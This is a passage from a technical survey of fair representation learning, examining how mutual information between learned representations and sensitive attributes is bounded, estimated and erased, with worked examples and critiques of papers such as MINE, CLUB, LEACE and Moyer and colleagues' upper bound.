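While C₂ exceeds its limit, λ₂ grows and the constraint gains weight. Once C₂ is within the limit, λ₂ shrinks and reconstruction gains weight instead. They proved that this gives the same optimum as the constrained problem if the encoder and decoder can represent any distribution. For real networks, their evidence was only experimental, and if the limit is set too low, there may be no available network that can meet it.

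### What Song and colleagues measured

The experiments used Adult, German and Heritage Health, a dataset of more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute in Heritage Health combined nine age bands with two genders, and methods built to compare two groups could not handle the resulting 18. On Adult and German, layers estimated to carry more information about the sensitive attribute also gave larger demographic parity gaps in logistic regression classifiers.

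To meet a given limit with fixed multipliers, they trained 25 versions with different settings. One run with adjustable multipliers took about as long as one of the 25 and gave a more informative layer. In a harder test on Adult, they required low information about gender for three definitions of fairness at once. Stanford AI Lab's *controllable fairness*, the researchers' own summary, gives these figures:

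| Quantity | Limit | Adjustable multipliers | Fixed multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful information | none | 9.94 | 9.34 |
| C₁ | 10 | 9.95 | 9.39 |
| Information about gender (demographic parity) | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| The same, given the outcome (equalized odds) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| The same, given a positive outcome (equal opportunity) | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Finding suitable fixed multipliers by repeated doubling took 12 times as much computation.

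The bound in the C₁ row guarantees only that I(T;S) is below 10, which is uninformative because a two-valued attribute carries at most 1 bit, or 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units (nats) usual in such software. All the protection therefore came from the adversarial terms. The figures are also not accurate to two decimals, since C₁ must be at least the sum of the useful information and the information about gender, but 9.94 and 0.08 add up to 10.02, which is more than 9.95.

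A single layer trained for several definitions of fairness was less fair by each definition than a layer trained for that one alone. On the Adult dataset, its demographic parity gap was 0.057, compared with 0.029 for a layer trained only for demographic parity with the 2018 adversarial method. But the second layer had an equalized-odds gap of 0.244, compared with 0.123 for the first.

The number of adversary updates per encoder update had no clear effect. Increasing it from 1 to 10 lowered the estimated mutual information from 0.10 to 0.06 on Adult but raised it from 0.17 to 0.28 on Health, still within the limit of 0.30. According to Stanford AI Lab, a major limitation is that ε restricts an approximation of unfairness and gives no formal guarantee for classifiers that others build later.

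### An upper bound without an adversary

Moyer and colleagues, whose paper appeared some months earlier, had found an upper bound that leaves useful information out of the penalty. Their encoder receives X but not S, so the layer depends only on the person's features and on independent noise. Once X is known, S adds nothing to what one can say about T, which means that I(T;S|X) = 0. The chain rule splits the information that T carries about X and S together in two ways:

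I(T;X) + I(T;S|X) = I(T;S) + I(T;X|S).

Dropping the zero term gives

I(T;S) = I(T;X) − I(T;X|S).

The layer's information about the group, I(T;S), equals its information about the features, I(T;X), minus the information it gives about the features once the group is known, I(T;X|S). Suppose an applicant's file consists of two independent fair coins, and the first is S. A layer that copies both has I(T;X) = 2 bits and I(T;X|S) = 1 bit, which leaves 1 bit about S. A layer that copies only the second coin has 1 − 1 = 0 bits about S. The identity also accounts for synergy. If X is the pair of coins from the opening section, where S records whether they differ, a layer that copies both again has 2 − 1 = 1 bit about S.

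A decoder that receives S makes the identity trainable. As in the work of Song and colleagues, I(T;X|S) is at least H(X|S) − L, and here it enters with a minus sign, so

I(T;S) ≤ I(T;X) + L − H(X|S).

Training therefore compresses the layer, which lowers I(T;X), while keeping enough information for the decoder to rebuild X with the help of S. In the example of the two coins in a file, storing the first coin adds 1 bit to I(T;X) without reducing L, because the decoder already has S. Storing the second coin also adds 1 bit but reduces L by 1 bit, so the bound stays the same. A bad decoder makes L too large, so the bound can be too high but never too low, whereas a bad adversary makes the estimate of I(T;S) too low.

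The upper bound that Moyer and colleagues minimised includes H(X|S), which is unknown for real data. Training can ignore this term because it is constant, but without its value the loss doesn't show how many bits of information about S remain, so they had no figure to report to a regulator.

They also had to approximate I(T;X), the average divergence between one person's distribution of T and the distribution over the whole population, which is a mixture with one component for every person. They replaced I(T;X) with the average divergence between pairs of people's distributions in a training batch, which has a simple formula for normal distributions. Averaged over all pairs, the pairwise divergence is at least as large as I(T;X), so this approximation also errs upwards.

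For a layer that also has to predict Y, the objective becomes

maximise I(T;Y) − (β + λ) I(T;X) − λ L,

where β is the weight on compression that the layer would have without any concern for S. The network has an encoder, a predictor of Y and a decoder that receives S. S is needed only in training, and the finished encoder works for people whose group is unknown.

Like Xie and colleagues, they derived adversarial training from I(T;S). They thought this training fails when the adversary predicts S less well than the best possible predictor and so gives the encoder misleading signals.

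### Compression alone

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, took the identity a step further and dropped the separate penalty on S. Their layer is a string of binary digits computed without noise, so I(T;X) is simply the entropy H(T), and training minimises

L + β H(T), with β = γ/(1+γ),

where γ is the weight that I(T;S) would have had as an explicit penalty. A second network predicts each digit from the earlier ones, and its cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(T). Unlike an adversary, it works with the encoder, because both gain when the string is easy to predict. On three benchmark datasets and a set of synthetic images, binary strings gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness than layers compressed by adding noise.

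Minimizing a weighted objective that includes an upper bound on the mutual information can still leave the mutual information above zero. Suppose S is a fair coin and F is a feature that agrees with S 90% of the time. Storing F in the layer adds β × 1 bit to the objective and lowers the decoder's loss by H(F|S) = 0.47 bits, the part of F that S does not explain. If β is below 0.47, the objective is lower with F in the layer, and F carries 0.53 bits about S. Removing F requires a higher β, which also removes features that have little to do with S but are hard to store.

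### What Moyer and colleagues measured

Moyer and colleagues compared their method with the Variational Fair Autoencoder and with Xie's adversary on German and Adult. The sensitive attribute was age in German and gender in Adult. Xie and colleagues had reported the reverse, but the data preparation they followed specifies gender for Adult. After training each encoder, Moyer and colleagues trained new adversaries on its output, with zero (logistic regression) to three hidden layers. The table gives results from a revised version of the paper, in which they corrected an error in their approximation and a bug in the evaluation code.

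| Method | German: accuracy on S | German: accuracy on Y | Adult: accuracy on S | Adult: accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger class | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.752 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| Adversary (Xie and colleagues) | 0.811 | 0.695 | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| Upper bound (Moyer and colleagues) | 0.698 | 0.710 | 0.776 | 0.842 |

The German dataset is too small to separate the methods clearly. On the Adult dataset, training with the upper bound gave the best accuracy on income and left less information about gender in the layer than the other methods did, against adversaries of every size. The layer was still far from invariant. An adversary predicted gender from it with 77.6% accuracy, so at most h(0.224) = 0.77 of the initial 0.91 bits of uncertainty about gender remained, and the layer carried at least 0.14 bits. The same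 calculation gives at least 0.39 bits for the Variational Fair Autoencoder and 0.40 for Xie's method.

These results contradict those of Xie and colleagues, who had found logistic regression no better than always guessing the larger group. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low adversary accuracy that Xie and colleagues reported for either earlier method, although they did reproduce Louizos's figures, which also came from logistic regression. They found that the adversary trained alongside Xie's encoder predicted S badly, while a new adversary of the same design predicted it easily when trained afterwards on the finished layer. This is the second way a lower bound can fall, since the encoder had hidden the information from only one particular adversary. Moyer and colleagues acknowledged that their adversary may have been stronger than the one Xie and colleagues built.

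They also trained a model on handwritten digits with the digit itself as S. Its decoder could then take an image of one digit and draw a different digit with the same slant and thickness, which suggests that the layer had kept the style and lost much of the digit's identity.

### Neural estimators: MINE

Around the same time, researchers began to use neural networks as general estimators of mutual information. Belghazi and colleagues introduced the best known of them in *MINE* (2018). A network f gives a score to each pair of a layer t and a group s. The estimate compares real pairs with pairs in which the groups have been shuffled among people:

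I(T;S) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln (average of e^f over shuffled pairs).

The inequality holds for any f, and training f to maximise the right side brings that side closer to the true mutual information. The two sides are equal when f is the logarithm of p(t,s) / (p(t) p(s)). For the single neuron that fires for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, this f gives the correct 0.029 bits, while an f with scores half as large gives 0.022 bits. With finite batches of data, noise can make the estimate too high or too low.

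MINE is therefore another lower bound, and minimising it carries the same risk as training against an adversary. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues nevertheless used it to train an encoder in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2021). They argued that the estimator does not compete with the encoder, so it can be trained to convergence before every encoder update without making the encoder's gradients vanish. They trained it for 80 steps per encoder update on images of digits and 40 on photographs of faces. However, the encoder is still trained to minimise the same quantity that the estimator is trained to maximise, and although more steps tighten the bound, it remains a lower bound.

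In their digit experiment, each digit has its own typical colour in the training images and a random colour in the test images. When the training colours varied least, an ordinary network recognised 47.6% of the test digits, Moyer and colleagues' method recognised 71.7%, and their method recognised 86.4%. On the Adult dataset, their method had an accuracy of 0.85 and a difference of 0.03 between men's and women's true-positive rates. That difference measures separation rather than demographic parity, so it is only weak evidence of how invariant the layer was.

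Ragonesi and colleagues also proposed choosing the trained model with the lowest estimated mutual information, provided it still fits the training data. Selecting by a lower bound is unreliable, because the lowest estimate may belong to the layer whose information the estimator underestimates most. They found that training became less stable as the penalty grew, and the estimator worked best with small layers and large batches.

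### CLUB, and when it is an upper bound

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, set out to provide an upper bound for cases where the goal is to minimise. Applied to a layer and a sensitive attribute, their quantity is

CLUB = (average of log₂ p(s|t) over real pairs) − (average of log₂ p(s|t) over shuffled pairs).

If p(s|t) is the true probability of the group given the layer, CLUB is never below I(T;S), and the two are equal only when T and S are independent. For the neuron above, CLUB is 0.1 × log₂(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.058 bits, about twice the true mutual information of 0.029 bits.

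In fair representation learning the true p(s|t) is unknown, so a network q(s|t) has to replace it. Cheng and colleagues say plainly that this version "no longer guarantees" an upper bound. Its error has an exact form:

learned CLUB − I(T;S) = KL(shuffled pairs ‖ q) − KL(real pairs ‖ q),

where q stands for the joint distribution that the network implies. The learned version is an upper bound if the network describes real pairs at least as well as it describes shuffled ones. Otherwise it is too low, by no more than the network's own divergence from the truth.

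That divergence can be large. In the example of the two coins, the best logistic regression predicts 0.5 for everyone, so all the logarithms are the same and the learned CLUB is 0, although the layer carries 1 bit about S. With the single neuron, if the network gives probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the learned CLUB is 0.012 bits, less than half the true value. The learned CLUB thus depends on a good predictor of S, as an adversarial loss does. An appendix of *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which concerns models that score the answers of language models, attempts to prove that the bound holds for any q, but the two coins are a counterexample.

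CLUB can work well when its network is well trained. Cheng and colleagues tested it on pairs of 20-dimensional variables with known mutual information. MINE and two other lower bounds mostly underestimated the true value, while CLUB overestimated it and had the smallest overall error. Cheng and colleagues named fairness as an application but ran their minimisation experiments on image classification. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (2022), a different method despite its name, aimed to minimise I(T;S). It returned to compression and a decoder that receives S because the adversarial bound is a lower bound, and minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that I(T;S) is small.

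### FairEnc: two estimators on eye scans

Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) have since compared CLUB with an alternative in a medical fairness task. In *FairEnc*, they trained a model to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from retinal scans and clinical notes. They started from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, and continued its training on Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset of 10,000 scans with notes. A single model handled all four sensitive attributes (race, gender, ethnicity and preferred language).

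The notes often mention these attributes. A language model rewrote each note once without them and five times with random ones, and training made the representations of each note's versions more similar. For the images, the researchers combined adversaries for the four attributes with a penalty on mutual information.

To compute the penalty, Elhabebe and colleagues learned a dictionary of 64 typical feature vectors and gave each scan 64 weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for closer entries. They averaged the weights within each group and over everyone in the batch, then applied the ordinary mutual information formula for a variable with 64 values. They preferred this method to MINE, which estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, because minimising a lower bound need not reduce the true value.

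The same objection applies to their own estimator. The averaged weights describe a dictionary entry drawn at random for each scan, so the estimate has the same weakness as Zemel's fairness loss. Apart from sampling error, it is a lower bound on the mutual information, and it can be zero for a layer that reveals every patient's group. Sampling error is also considerable. Each batch has only 32 scans and the dataset is heavily unbalanced by race and language, so a batch may contain one member of a small group or none.

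The comparison with CLUB replaced only the estimator and reused the adversaries as CLUB's network. The table also includes a version with no penalty on mutual information. Gaps are averages over the four attributes, in percentage points. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients with glaucoma above patients without it, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. All figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

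| Penalty on mutual information | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.02 ± 2.34 | 14.06 ± 2.69 | 74.97 ± 0.80 |
| CLUB | 8.20 ± 4.00 | 11.83 ± 6.49 | 73.08 ± 1.22 |
| Dictionary | 5.14 ± 1.24 | 8.72 ± 2.42 | 73.98 ± 3.00 |

Elhabebe and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is more effective and more stable. Its averages are better than CLUB's in every column, but with three runs and overlapping spreads, the differences could be due to chance. CLUB's demographic parity gap is larger than the gap with no penalty, but that difference could also be due to chance.

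The complete model improved on the original CLIP in most respects. AUC rose from 68.4 to 74.0, and the demographic parity gap fell from 9.7 to 3.2 points for race and from 10.1 to 7.9 for language, though it rose from 5.3 to 7.3 for ethnicity. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the image features on 1,158 scans from 656 patients in Egypt, taken with a different kind of camera. There, the complete model had a smaller gap between men and women than CLIP (1.1 points versus 2.2) but a lower AUC (71.7 versus 75.1).

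## 2019 to 2024: why ordinary networks can keep all information about the group

While some researchers were looking for better estimates of I(T;S), others studying how neural networks learn had found a problem with a related quantity, I(X;T), the information a layer carries about the network's input. In a deterministic network, which always computes the same activations from the same input, I(X;T) usually does not depend on the weights, so training cannot change it. The same can be true of I(T;S), in which case training cannot reduce it, even with a penalty.

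### Why information about the input does not fall

Suppose a feature X is a random number between 0 and 1, and a neuron copies it to its output T. The first binary digit of T gives 1 bit about X, and the first ten digits give 10 bits. The digits never end, so I(X;T) is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved more generally that I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for almost all weights, even in layers with fewer neurons than the network has inputs. "Almost all" means that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. The result requires features with a continuous probability density over at least part of their range. It also requires an activation function that either has a positive slope everywhere, like the sigmoid and tanh,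 or stretches and shrinks distances only by bounded factors, like the leaky ReLU.

In a dataset of finitely many people, I(X;T) is finite but still constant. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that with an activation function like tanh, almost every choice of weights gives different activations to different inputs. If the dataset has n distinct people, T then identifies each of them, and I(X;T) = log₂ n before, during and after training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) attributes this to the network's ability to encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of the activations.

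### What the binned measurements recorded

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that training does change I(X;T). They trained a small tanh network, with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, on an artificial task with 4,096 possible inputs. To calculate the information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. The calculated information rose briefly, then declined for most of training. They called the decline compression and argued that it explains why deep networks do well on new data. Saxe and colleagues repeated the measurements in 2018 and found compression with tanh but not with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

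The exact value of I(X;T) in the tanh network is log₂ 4096 = 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that binned values approach the exact value only as the bins become infinitely fine. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with progressively smaller bins, the curves flattened at 12 bits. They concluded that the binned figure measures clustering. As training pushes tanh neurons towards −1 and +1, inputs with the same label move close together and share bins.

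They also found that keeping the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular removed nearly all the compression, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without this restriction. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with binary neurons, whose information is finite and can change. They similarly found that compression was common but not consistently associated with better performance on new data.

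Binning can mislead in the same way about a sensitive attribute. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.501 for everyone in group A and 0.502 for everyone in group B. With 30 bins, both values fall into the same bin, so the binned estimate of I(T;S) is zero, although the exact value is 1 bit. A producer who measures the binned activations but releases the exact ones reveals everyone's group to the user.

### From the input to the sensitive attribute

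Cerrato and colleagues applied these results to fair representation learning in their ten-year review. Their Theorem 1 concerns deterministic networks whose activation function is one-to-one, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. It states that every layer then satisfies

I(T;S) = I(X;S).

Their proof compares entropies, but a shorter one applies the data-processing inequality twice. T is a function of X, so I(T;S) ≤ I(X;S). If the whole map from X to T is one-to-one, X is also a function of T, so I(X;S) ≤ I(T;S). This proof also covers continuous features, whose entropy is infinite. Cerrato and colleagues state the theorem for populations in which the features depend on S only through the true outcome Y. Neither proof needs this assumption, which would be unrealistic in lending because, even among people who repay, where they live may depend on their ethnicity.

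Cerrato and colleagues wrote in 2022 that I(T;S) is infinite for layers with sigmoid or tanh neurons. This is a slip, because the infinite quantity is I(X;T). I(T;S) cannot exceed the entropy of S, which is at most 1 bit for two groups. The actual problem is that I(T;S) does not depend on the weights in a one-to-one network.

The information in a ReLU layer can depend on the network's parameters. If the layer's offsets are negative enough, every neuron outputs 0 for everybody and the layer carries no information. The same paper's description of this information as finite but independent of the parameters is therefore too strong, and the later review lists ReLU among the exceptions to the theorem.

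### A one-to-one activation does not make the layer one-to-one

The theorem assumes a one-to-one activation function, but its proof needs the whole layer to be one-to-one. Multiplying by the weight matrix, which comes before the activation function, can merge different inputs. Suppose the features are a pair X = (S,U), where U is independent of S, and the layer is one sigmoid neuron with weights (0,1). Then

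T = σ(0 × S + 1 × U) = σ(U).

The activation function is one-to-one, so U can be recovered exactly from T, but T contains no information about S. With two equally large groups, I(X;S) is 1 bit and I(T;S) is 0, so the theorem fails for this layer. A deterministic network with a sigmoid activation can therefore produce a perfectly fair representation.

For a layer with at least as many neurons as inputs, almost all weight matrices are one-to-one, in which case the theorem holds for the entire population. A layer with fewer neurons than inputs always maps some different possible inputs to the same output, but it may not do so for any two people in a given dataset.

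To see how rarely that happens, suppose U is a credit band from 1 to 10, with all bands equally common in both groups. S is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, and the neuron's weights are (a,1), so T = σ(aS + U). If a = 0.001, someone in band 3 has the sum 3 or 3.001, depending on their group. The third decimal place reveals everyone's group, so I(T;S) is 1 bit. The same is true for every other value of a except the whole numbers from −9 to 9. If a = 1, a person in band 4 of the first group and a person in band 3 of the second both have the sum 4. Only the lowest and highest sums then reveal a group, and I(T;S) is 0.1 bits. I(T;S) is zero only when a = 0. An encoder could find the right weights, but it would almost never reach them by chance.

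Continuous features behave differently. If U follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a weight of a = 0.2 shifts one group's curve by 0.2. The two curves overlap almost completely, and T carries only about 0.007 bits about S. As a approaches 0, I(T;S) falls smoothly to 0, even though I(X;T) remains infinite.

But the producer has only a sample from this population. No two people in the sample have the same U, so each person has their own value of T. Computing the information from the observed frequencies therefore gives the full H(S) for every value of a, including a = 0, and would do so even if a coin toss had decided each person's group. Theorem 1 is thus most damaging to methods that compute the information exactly on the training data. Estimating the information in the population requires an assumption about how T is distributed between the observed points, for example that the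 distribution varies smoothly.

### An objective without a slope

Even where some weights remove the information, training may be unable to find them. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With discrete data, I(T;S) can change only when the network starts or stops giving two inputs the same activations. Most small weight changes therefore leave I(T;S) constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Amjad and Geiger made this argument about I(X;T) and I(T;Y), and Cerrato and colleagues extended it to I(T;S).

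In the credit band example, I(T;S) is 1 bit for every a except the whole numbers from −9 to 9. Its gradient at a = 0.4 is therefore zero, so gradient descent would not move an encoder that starts there towards 0. ReLU neurons can merge inputs over a range of weights, but the objective is also constant within that range.

The methods of the previous sections avoided this problem by minimising a substitute for the mutual information, such as an adversary's score or a bound on the information. Amjad and Geiger observed the same of networks trained to compress their input, and credited the good results to these substitutes and to added noise. They thought it might be better to design penalties for the desired properties directly.

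### Noise and coarse outputs

A network can lose information about S if it adds noise, rounds its activations coarsely or merges inputs in some other way. Noise also supplies the missing gradient. In the credit-band example, suppose the layer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sum aS + U. At a = 0.001, the sums 3 and 3.001 become practically indistinguishable, and I(T;S) drops from 1 bit to about 0.00002 bits. I(T;S) now varies smoothly with a, so gradient descent can reduce it further. The user must receive the noisy values, as with the Variational Fair Autoencoder, because the sums without noise still reveal every group.

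A moderate amount of noise may reduce accuracy only slightly. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to every hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5.

Calculating mutual information still takes a lot of computation, because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For one small network, the theoretical error bound called for 4 billion samples, but the experiment used 4 million after a check showed that more samples did not change the result.

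Noise makes it possible to remove information about the group but does not ensure its removal, as Moyer and colleagues had already shown by testing the Variational Fair Autoencoder. Cerrato and colleagues later tested both deterministic and random encoders on a much larger scale.

Coarse rounding works only if the layer is narrow enough. Goldfeld and colleagues reduced every activation in the digit network to its sign. In every layer, nearly all of 10,000 images still had different patterns, because a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns. Rounding also leaves the objective flat, since a small change in the weights usually doesn't change any rounded activations. Amjad and Geiger recommend treating the output as a probability, so that the objective varies smoothly with the weights. Stochastic binary neurons combine this idea with a coarse output.

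Computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a sigmoid neuron returns exactly 1 for every input above about 17, so its output doesn't distinguish between those inputs. Cerrato and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to networks with infinite precision. Rounding can remove information about S, but the producer can't control which information it removes.

### Counting only the information that someone can use

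A neuron whose third decimal place reveals the group has the same mutual information with S as one that outputs the group directly, because relabelling the values of T, however complicated the rule, does not change mutual information. The two neurons are very different to a bank that uses simple scorecards, which can easily use the group information only in the second neuron.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that does take the user's abilities into account. One first chooses a family V of predictors, for example all logistic regressions. Each predictor f gives a probability f(s|t) to every group s after seeing t, and the family must also allow predictors that ignore t. The uncertainty that remains for this family is

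H_V(S|T) = lowest average of −log₂ f(S|T) over all f in V,

and the usable information is

I_V(T→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|T),

where H_V(S) is the lowest loss without seeing T. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family it is at most I(T;S), as long as the predictors that ignore T can match the true shares of the groups. It is zero whenever T and S are independent, but it can also be zero when they are not.

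The table compares the measures for the neuron that computes aS + U from group and credit band. All figures are in bits.

| Weight a | Exact I(T;S) | I(T;S) with noise of 0.1 | Usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.00002 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The adversary's lower bound on I(T;S) in the previous section is in effect an estimate of usable information, where V is the set of the adversary's possible settings. Xu and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions, several adversarial methods minimise usable information. They also proved that one can estimate it reliably from a limited sample if V is simple enough. As long as V stays that simple, the error with N people typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, in principle regardless of how many neurons the layer has.

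A drawback of usable information is that it does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, but a reader can use that information only after decrypting it. Similarly, the two coins from the opening section, T₁ and T₂, give logistic regression no usable information about whether they differ. Adding the product T₁T₂ as a third input raises the usable information to 1 bit, because S = T₁ + T₂ − 2T₁T₂ is linear in the three inputs.

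A producer who has reduced the usable information to zero cannot guarantee that the sensitive attribute is safe from a user with a better model, or even from one who transforms the data first. Xu and colleagues tested this on the Adult, German and Heritage Health datasets by training representations against one class of neural networks and then trying to recover the sensitive attribute with another. The representations usually leaked least to the class they had been trained against.

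Whether usable information is an adequate criterion therefore depends on who chooses the user's model. If a regulator requires lenders to use linear scorecards, information that only a deep network could extract may do little harm. If the user may choose any model, which is the usual assumption in fair representation learning, the producer has to guess the strongest model anyone will use.

### Linear erasure

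*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear predictors, which add a weighted sum of the activations to a constant, can do no better than a constant guess of S if and only if the layer's average activations are the same in every group. This holds for every convex loss function, including the one used in logistic regression. An equivalent condition is that every neuron has zero covariance with S.

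If the averages of T are equal across groups, no linear predictor of the group can do better than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group, and equal averages of T make that average prediction the same for every group. Conversely, if the averages differ, logistic regression can use the difference to improve on a constant guess.

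LEACE changes a layer just enough to meet this condition. For two groups coded 0 and 1, the procedure starts with ŝ(t), the best linear prediction of S by least squares. The edited layer is

r(t) = t − c (ŝ(t) − p), with c = Cov(T,S) / Var(ŝ(T)),

where p is the share of people with S = 1. Among all edits that multiply the layer by a matrix and add a constant, this one removes the covariance with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

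Suppose a layer has two neurons, T₁ = S + U and T₂ = U, with U again independent of S. The best linear prediction of S is T₁ − T₂, which equals S. LEACE subtracts this prediction from the first neuron and adds back its average, p, so the edited layer is (U + p, U). Here, that removes all information about S. The producer needs S to fit the formula, but not to apply it to new people.

Making the groups' averages equal does not generally remove all information about the group. The neuron in the earlier example outputs 0 for everyone in group A and −1 or +1 with equal probability in group B. Its average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE would change nothing, but its mutual information with S is 1 bit. A linear rule can still treat the groups differently. For example, a lender who approves everyone with an activation above 0.5 approves half of group B and nobody in group A. Belrose and colleagues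 list statistical parity for linear classifiers among their equivalent conditions, but this applies to average scores, not to decisions made with a cut-off.

The researchers tested LEACE on representations of short biographies from the language model BERT. After the edit, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. The existing profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158. The retrained result applies to a user who trains a new model on such data.

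He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found another kind of leak that remains after LEACE. They asked whether a linear predictor can recover S among people with the same outcome Y. Suppose it cannot, so that the layer's average depends only on the outcome: m₁ for positive outcomes and m₀ for negative ones. If group s has the base rate b_s (the share of its members whose outcome is positive), the group's overall average is

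m₀ + b_s (m₁ − m₀).

When base rates differ, these averages can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear model cannot use the layer to predict Y. Therefore, if the layer keeps some linear information about Y, it also keeps some about S, either overall or within at least one outcome.

He and colleagues observed this leak in four image models, using 85 pairs of face attributes. In chest X-rays, the outcome was a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already been treated. After LEACE, an attack on the representation predicted the tube less accurately overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure looked successful. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

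### Erasing nonlinear information

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no efficient method can protect a representation against every nonlinear predictor without damaging it, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the features might contain S in encrypted form, so the producer could not find what to remove. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still described the problem as largely open.

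Applying linear erasure to many nonlinear functions of the layer protects only against linear predictors in the new space, and a user can apply further nonlinear functions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, showed that earlier nonlinear methods still leave gender partly recoverable from biographies. Their method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly smooth functions of T can correlate with functions of S and is closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero in the population only if T and S are independent.

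Obliviator removes the dependence in small steps, and after each one it adjusts the representation to make information about the task easier to preserve. This lets the researchers plot how much usefulness the representation loses with each reduction in leakage. Representations from more capable language models, which separate different kinds of information better, lost less. Training relies on a finite sample, so a low HSIC is evidence of near-independence but doesn't prove it.

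Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, made the necessary assumption about the data explicit. They suppose that X = f(U,S), where U is independent of S and different pairs (U,S) give different features. This is the example X = (S,U) with the two parts mixed by an unknown function. A decoder reconstructs X from T and S, as in the method of Moyer and colleagues.

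If the reconstruction is perfect and T is independent of S, then for discrete data

I(X;T) = H(X|S) = H(U).

T is a function of X, so I(X;T) = H(T), and the independence of T and S gives H(T) = H(T|S). Within one group, X and T determine each other, so H(T|S) = H(X|S). The layer has therefore lost all information about S and kept everything else. With the ten credit bands, the weights (0,1) achieve this and preserve log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

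On the biographies, this method kept more information about profession than Obliviator at the same level of leakage, although its training used no profession labels. But the theorem assumes a layer that meets both conditions, which Simai and colleagues say training does not guarantee. No layer can meet both if the useful part of the features depends on S, as it does when repayment rates differ between groups. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused only small losses.

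## 2021: how many bits allow how large a gap in decisions

A producer who insists on exactly zero information about the group may have to discard everything useful. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, give a general condition under which this happens. Its simplest case has a single yes-or-no feature X, which is 1 for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose the encoder sees only X, and outputs some value t with probability u if X = 1 and v if X = 0. Then

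P(T=t|S=A) = 0.6u + 0.4v,

P(T=t|S=B) = 0.4u + 0.6v.

The two are equal only if u = v. A group-invariant layer must therefore ignore X, which makes it useless for every task.

Zamani and colleagues relax the requirement to I(T;S) ≤ ε and call this "bounded statistical parity". But ε is measured in bits, whereas demographic parity compares approval rates. In the example, a layer that copies X behaves like the single neuron in the opening section, whose 0.029 bits allow a gap of 20 percentage points. To choose ε, the producer needs a general conversion from bits to gaps in approval rates.

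### From bits to approval rates

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that such a conversion exists. Let π be the share of one of two groups, and let Δ be the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses only T. Their Theorem 2 is

I(T;S) ≥ g(π, Δ),

where g is zero when there is no gap and strictly increases with Δ. A limit on I(T;S) is therefore also a limit on g, and so on the gap. It applies to every classifier, however powerful.

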